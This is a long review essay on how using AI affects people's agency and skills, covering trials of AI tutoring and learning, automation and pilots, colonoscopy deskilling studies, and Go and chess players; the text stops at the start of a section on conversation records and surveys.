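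In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. They were also more satisfied with the process. How far they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to their choice, so they seemed to want some control but not necessarily much.

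This is good news for forecast accuracy, because a small concession persuades people to use a better method, but it is less reassuring for anyone concerned about agency. If a model forecasts a test score of 70 and the user may move it by two points, the final forecast will be between 68 and 72 even if the user is convinced that the student will score 40. The user may feel in control even though the model has almost entirely determined the forecast.

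### Whether a final say amounts to agency

How often a person overrules an AI doesn't show how much agency they have. In the invented example, Brian and Jane each overrule the AI 4 times in 100, but Brian is correcting its mistakes and Jane is making her own. If the AI had made no errors, Brian would have had no reason to overrule it. He would still have influenced the decisions, because he would have objected if the AI had given a wrong answer.

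As with group discussions, a better test is whether people respond differently when the advice is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without rewards or feedback followed right advice about 88% of the time and wrong advice 80%. This 8-point gap is a rough measure of how much their own judgement affected the outcome. With rewards and feedback, the gap was about 35 points. Both groups had the same right to refuse, but the second group used it much more. The comparison is imprecise because people chose when to consult the chatbot, but it shows that agency depends on conditions beyond a formal right to refuse.

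Even an unused veto may be worth having, because a person who accepts every recommendation can still stop using the AI or refuse a recommendation that is accurate but unacceptable for other reasons. These experiments cannot establish how much that is worth, because nearly all of their questions had one right answer. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may know which they prefer, and no adviser can correct that preference. The AI has made the choice if the patient would have accepted either recommendation just as readily, but the decision is the patient's own if they considered both options before agreeing.

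People also exercise agency by deciding whether to ask the AI. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether its answers were right. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues removed this choice by displaying the AI's answer automatically, though participants could still ignore it. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

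## Trials that take the AI away and test what people can still do

A person who defers to a good AI will score well while the AI is available, even if they know nothing about the subject. Results achieved with an AI therefore measure the pair's performance, and researchers need to take the AI away and test the person alone to measure that person's own ability.

These trials also need a comparison group that did the same work without AI, because people usually improve with practice. After a year of watching Dana, Brian may play Pandemic better than he did at the start but worse than if he had planned his own turns.

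Sometimes AI improves people's work only while they are using it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two earlier studies with this result. In one, people wrote better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone. In the other, consultants without technical training did better data-science work with AI, but lost the advantage when they lost access. The researchers in the second study compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before, so neither result is evidence of harm. Evidence of harm would require people who have used AI to do worse alone than people who never had it.

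### Fifteen minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in three experiments with 1,222 adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

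| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap reported in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. A person who couldn't do fractions would fail the second requirement when working alone but could meet it by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept most of its weakest participants.

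The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by having everyone first do three easy problems alone and basing the exclusions on those. The researchers then excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions these people had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

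In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, taken from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group had the AI for the first five questions and the other didn't, then both groups did three alone. On those three, people who had used the AI scored 13 points lower and skipped more questions.

Skipped problems counted as wrong, so the gaps reflect both wrong answers and skipped problems. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used AI solved about 71% in the first experiment and 79% in the second, compared with about 83% in both experiments for the others. Nothing depended on the answers, so some people may have skipped problems they could have solved, whereas a student in an exam would have more reason to keep trying.

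Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. An AI that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out that they can. The experiments tested neither explanation.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The remaining 12%, who reported not using it at all, solved 89%.

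People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The third group, who ignored the AI, worked under nearly the same conditions as the comparison group and had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were probably more determined, and those who asked only for hints may have been too.

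A trial in a Turkish high school comes closer to separating the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the kind of person receiving it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave pupils one of two tools built on GPT-4, or neither. One tool worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a guided tutor told to give hints without giving away the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions and were then tested without AI.

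*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, compares pupils who used AI with pupils who never had it. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher and pupils with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, while the guided tutor largely removed this harm. For example, if pupils without AI scored 30 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam, pupils with the chatbot would score about 44 in practice and 50 in the exam. Pupils with the guided tutor would score about 68 in practice and roughly 60 in the exam.

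Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to learning. Both tools looked very successful during practice, but even the guided tutor, which more than doubled practice scores, did not produce a comparable gain on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The ordinary chatbot gave answers more readily than the guided tutor, but it also sometimes made mistakes, whereas the guided tutor's instructions included the correct solutions. Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because people in the fraction experiments still did worse afterwards even though the AI had the correct solutions.

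*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same split between assisted and unassisted work in a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the early-access group had the system, its homework scores were about 2.6 points higher than the other group's, after adjustment for earlier work. On a midterm exam without AI, the early-access group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5. After adjustment, the early-access group scored 2.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Early access may therefore have reduced exam scores modestly or had no effect, but the better homework clearly did not lead to much better exam scores.

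### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers need to learn new tools for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had asked them to do the tasks as fast as they could.

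Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. That skill matters most for checking an AI's work, so engineers who learn less while using AI could later be less able to oversee it. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

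The researchers watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted those with AI into six styles of use.

| What the engineer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
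| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Let the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI. On these figures, engineers could use the AI without scoring lower if they asked it to explain things. The seven who asked only about concepts were also faster than the average engineer without AI.

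The groups are tiny, however, and the engineers chose their own style, so curious people may both ask for explanations and remember more. The researchers also labelled styles as high-scoring or low-scoring after seeing the scores, so a large gap between them is unsurprising. Anthropic does not claim that the style caused the result.

Still, the usual advice to try first and ask later may need correcting. The two engineers with the highest scores started by taking the AI's code. According to Anthropic, they worked almost exactly like those who let the AI write everything, except that they then asked questions to check their own understanding. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but getting an answer early may do less harm to people who then study it.

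### People who kept what the AI had taught them

The best evidence that workers can learn from an AI's answers comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 agents while their company introduced an AI that suggested replies to customers. Shen and Tamkin report that agents resolved 15% more issues on average, and that less experienced people tend to gain most in this kind of work. The software sometimes failed, so the researchers could also see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used the AI for some time still worked faster than they had before it was introduced.

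An agent who reads a suggested reply sees how a good colleague might handle the problem, decides whether to send the reply, and finds out at once how the customer reacts. Similar problems come up many times a week. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem gets a number, with no example of how to solve the next one. But the outages mainly show that the agents stayed fast, which could be because they understood the products better or because they had memorised some useful phrases.

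Tutoring trials also produce gains, some in ordinary classrooms over many weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial by Google and Fab AI with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Teachers set the aims and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs, with one typing while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. The teacher ended with a class discussion.

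A separate company wrote and ran the tests given before and after the trial. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with Gemini, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the effect could be very small or large. Only half the test questions covered material from those weeks, so the gain was not limited to a few rehearsed topics.

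Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. But pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for a pupil one below. A guiding question does little to help a pupil who lacks the knowledge to answer it or has trouble reading it.

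*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in which human tutors either wrote their own messages or checked and corrected an AI's drafts. Pupils who had received the corrected drafts solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had only human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Tutors nearly always know more than their pupils, so a large gap in skill does not have to stop the weaker partner from learning. Dana could teach Brian to plan a cure, though the team might lose a few games while he learned.

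Other trials compared AI with ordinary study. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for problems in their own classes, such as a lack of feedback outside class hours. Students' results improved by 0.32 standard deviations. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a similar gain of 0.33 among British pupils revising for science exams. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the AI tutor, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

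Researchers who test AI as a way of learning do not typically find harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines 14 other studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). In the paper's own experiment, a single study session with AI raised test scores by about a quarter more than a session without it, but this advantage later faded. Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the early advantage may have come from cheating.

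### A tutor that few students used

One of the most widely discussed trials found a large loss, although it is doubtful that the AI's help caused it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026). This Liu is not the one behind the fraction experiments. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses, and the rest taught without it (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026).

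When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant. Students' participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also lower, by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

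These results may not come from students copying answers and learning less, though they seem to fit that pattern. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across everyone would require them to lose nearly two standard deviations each, on average. That is enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom, in many cases after one session.

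If the difference is real, something else must explain most of it. Students might have treated an official assistant as permission to use other chatbots, or instructors might have taught differently. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also have affected the grades. Final grades can include homework, so they don't purely measure what students can do unassisted. The trial is a reason to check what happens when a university introduces an AI assistant, but it gives little evidence about how the assistant affects the people who use it.

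The trial is also not a fair test of guided tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a mode that leads students towards a solution, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term.

### What separates harm from gain

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students either only a textbook, an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, or the tutor throughout. The students could earn money in an exam. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who had it throughout did significantly better than those who had to wait. This is evidence against a version of the most obvious explanation, that people learn if they try a problem before the AI helps.

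This counts against a blanket rule that people must start alone, but reading differs from solving problems. A quick explanation can help a student who is stuck on the second page understand the next ten, while getting the answer to a fraction problem leaves the student nothing to do. Whether people start alone seems to matter less than whether they still do the kind of thinking that the later test requires. That was calculating in the fraction experiments, and largely reading code and finding errors in the Trio quiz. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own.

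For the same reason, the effect of the AI depends on what it replaces. In the fraction experiments, people without AI practised and saw a correction after every mistake, which is already a good way to learn. The AI replaced that practice. Fischer and colleagues' comparison group had only a textbook, so the tutor added explanations those students would not otherwise have had. The same AI could therefore help a pupil with no teacher but set back one who would otherwise have done the exercises.

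Of these trials, the Turkish one provides the strongest evidence that the kind of help matters, because pupils did not choose between the chatbot and the guided tutor. The Sierra Leone result supports this too, but teachers there also planned the lessons and led the discussions, so Gemini's tendency to withhold answers cannot explain the whole result. Teachers' involvement may also explain some of the success in the 19 universities. Barshay describes a mathematics tutor in Arizona for which teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils used it for at least two problems a week, and they scored higher at the end of the year, but they may have been keener on mathematics.

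Both short and long trials have found harm, and both have found benefits. People did worse after 15 minutes of fractions and after four long sessions in Turkey, and better after a single study session and after eight weeks in Sierra Leone. Length matters more for knowing whether an effect lasts. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz just after the tasks. Neither study can therefore distinguish a loss that lasts ten minutes, which would hardly matter, from a much more serious one that grows with every session.

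### Lost skill and learning that never took place

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming. Most of the deskilling in these trials is a failure to form new skills. None of Shen and Tamkin's engineers had used Trio before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and the pupils in Turkey were practising topics from their current course. In both cases, people who used AI learned less than they would have without it.

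The fraction experiments look more like a loss of skill, because most adults learned fractions years earlier. In the second experiment, people who had asked for answers solved 76% of the easy problems at the start and 65% of the final ones, while the comparison group stayed about level. But the final problems were harder, since two of the three took more than one step and the first problems took only one each. The comparison group had just practised multi-step problems, which probably made up for the added difficulty.

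One of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during the practice. People without AI had either worked out the answer, 11/20, or tried and then seen the solution, while people with AI might only have copied the AI's answer. Those who copied could therefore do worse on the final problems without having forgotten anything they knew before the practice.

People who had used the AI may also have become less willing to keep trying, at least for a few minutes. This could be a broader loss than lower scores, since a person who gives up sooner will practise less at everything. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the increase in skipping was clear in the first and third experiments but not in the second.

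These trials don't measure the rate of skill decay that the theoretical models need. A 15-minute comparison can measure the value of missed practice, but not how quickly an established skill fades when an AI does the work every day. To measure that, researchers have to follow people who had the skill before they started using the AI, such as experienced doctors, and test them again after months of use.

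## What happened to pilots, doctors and professional players

Factories and airlines handed much of their skilled work to machines decades before chatbots existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how this affects the people who stay on to supervise, mainly in industries such as chemical processing. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

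Taking over from automation is hard because the operator is out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again, and they usually have to step in when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than normal. They also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

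People can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a more basic problem when a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable but not whether it is right, and is still responsible for it.

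Operators could dislike automatic control even when it worked. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, night-shift operators turned it off and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. The loss of skill might take a generation to appear, because the first supervisors had run their plants by hand and still drew on that experience. Their successors would never have it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would rarely have to act.

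### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, since they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their working lives supervising automatic systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All had practised flying without an autopilot or computed guidance in their early training, but only two still did so even occasionally.

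The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. When flying arrivals by hand, they kept to the assigned course in 95 of 96 cases. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 19% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases.

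The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All but one of the pilots could still tune in a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the older equipment. But four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Four read out an instruction to descend and then did not do so. Only one of the 16 completed the whole sequence without an error of this kind.

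Pilots had similar difficulties with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of failures and made one altimeter give false readings. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All but one pilot followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Half the pilots got no more than two such warnings, while the others got between 4 and 13.

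Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots kept these skills only if they followed the flight in their heads while the computer flew it. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. On autopilot, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without any guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots, and weaker pilots may both daydream more and make more mistakes.

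The experiment also lacked a baseline because the pilots had not taken the same tests years earlier, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older study that did have a baseline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a set standard, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots supervise a flight several times a week.

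The two studies suggest revising Bainbridge's account, which expected both physical and mental skills to fade. If mental skills fade first, automation weakens the skills a person most needs to check a machine's decisions. A pilot can seem competent at the controls and still fail to notice that the aircraft is heading to the wrong place.

Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and the FAA repeated this in broader guidance in 2022. Such practice helps maintain hand-flying, the skill Casner and colleagues found best preserved. It would do less for navigation and fault-finding unless pilots also worked out for themselves where the aircraft was and what came next. Practice can also be too narrow. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling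 instrument readings in their airline's training did no better in the simulator, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge warned that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault and recommended teaching general strategies.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had spent more than ten years using an automated accounting system that did not use AI. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

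### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence on AI suggests a much faster decline. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on only some days, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

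Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

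Three months is a short time to forget a skill these doctors had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to an AI's support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If they are right, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped fully using it, which is closer to automation bias than to forgetting.

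The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations for the drop. In the second period, the date of an examination determined whether a patient got AI, which is a reasonable way to compare examinations with and without it. But all the doctors began using the system within a few weeks of each other, so there was no comparison group of doctors who never had it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible causes.

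Patients in the second period were younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from further down a waiting list may have had fewer growths to find.

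A change in patients could also explain the results with AI. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had become so inattentive that even the AI could not make up for it, but a healthier group of patients would lower the detection rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues propose a third explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points compared with unassisted work in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 compared with the months before.

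The drop was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of it. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may have been mainly the less dangerous ones.

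In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this need not be harmful. They and other correspondents recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already did so in nearly half of their examinations. If the drop was real and the AI caused it, even such frequent practice did not prevent it.

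In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as generating hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. They also cite research that, unlike the experiment by Casner and colleagues, found that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Pilots may therefore not keep their hand-flying skills in every setting.

### Later studies that found no decline

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial with a stronger design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

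| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After they stopped using the AI, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times what they had been at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.70. The Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

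Some features of the trial could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, so they may never have relied on it enough to become careless. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and would probably have improved in that time anyway. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

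Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marker might lose that habit once they no longer see it.

A third study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. These doctors also kept switching between assisted and unassisted work, yet their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved at unassisted detection over time, and the others stayed about the same.

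This study also has weaknesses. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the team included developers of the AI system. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it, but the unassisted group had 31 invasive cancers and the assisted group had 16. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to differences between the patients that they had not measured, so matching had evidently not made the two groups fully alike.

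The Polish result is a warning, but later studies have not yet confirmed it. None of the three studies had a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, and all three tested systems that only point out things for the doctor to look at. An AI that also made the diagnosis would take over more of the doctor's thinking.

A lost skill may also stop mattering. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good reason not to try to preserve every old skill. But the technology took years to reach that point, and patients who had complications in the meantime still needed someone who could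 perform open surgery.

### Go players who improved

Go programs suddenly overtook professional players in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and strong programs soon became widely available. In 2023 Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning with what it would have been after the program's choice of move. By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

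Some of this improvement may be imitation. A player who memorises a program's favourite opening moves will score better when a program grades the play, and a copied move counts as new if no professional had played it before. But the players still had to make these moves work against a human opponent without help. Professionals had evidently been able to improve even though a program played far better than any person.

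Better play did not make everyone content. Lee Sedol was still a skilled Go player when he retired in 2019, but his skill had lost part of its value to him. He explained that even the best player in the world would now face an opponent nobody could beat.

### Chess teams with less and less to add

Chess players have also used programs during games. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3. With a computer to check both players' calculations, Kasparov's advantage had nearly disappeared.

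In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters with their own engines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the engines, for example in choosing which positions to examine more deeply. For a while, a person could add a great deal to a stronger partner without being an especially strong player.

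Engines have since become far stronger and leave people fewer mistakes to correct. In correspondence chess, where the international federation allows engines, players still choose openings and decide where to spend computing time, but nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. Both sides have a person and an engine, so the draws don't show whether the people add anything. A fairer test would match a player and engine against the same engine running alone for the same time.

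*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) surveyed 84 sets of related chess studies published since 2023 and found relatively little work on human–AI collaboration. It also warns that better play by a person with help does not by itself establish complementarity. People probably now add little to an engine's choice of moves, though nobody seems to have measured how little.

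### Studying with a program and working with one

Go professionals study with a program and then play without it, so every serious game is an unassisted test. They have a strong reason to understand the program's moves, because they must find their own when an opponent does something unexpected. After the game, the program can show them how good each alternative move would have been. This fits the randomised trials of learning, in which people tended to do well if they still did the thinking that the later test required.

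The Polish doctors had the AI during the work itself, and they got much less feedback than Go players do. A bad move in Go may lose the game within the hour, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually sees what looks like a normal examination, and may never hear of it if the patient develops cancer years later. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through using it and finding out whether it was effective, so doctors can't learn from a growth they don't know they missed.

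The contrast is not absolute, since the better doctors in the study by Okumura and colleagues seem to have learned from an AI they used at work. A doctor who searches the screen before the AI's marker appears finds out at once whether it matches their own finding, and so learns more from the same picture than a doctor who waits for the marker.

Professional records are also biased, because Go players who fail to keep up lose their places in tournaments. The games of those who remain may improve even if some careers suffered. But a doctor whose detection rate falls usually keeps seeing patients.

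Researchers still need such records, since short trials cannot follow a skill over decades or show how a profession reorganises its work. But whole professions tend to adopt a technology at about the same time, while their patients, training and equipment also change, which makes the technology's effect hard to isolate. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI, in random order. Hospitals could also introduce an AI on randomly chosen dates, so that researchers could compare those using it with those still waiting.

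Even these trials would mostly involve people who learned their profession before AI was introduced. The 747 pilots had all trained on older navigation equipment, and the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A doctor who has used AI since the first day of training has no pre-AI score for comparison. Researchers would have to compare that doctor with colleagues who trained without AI to find out what the doctor never learned, and such colleagues will become harder to find.

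## Conversation records and surveys of people who use AI

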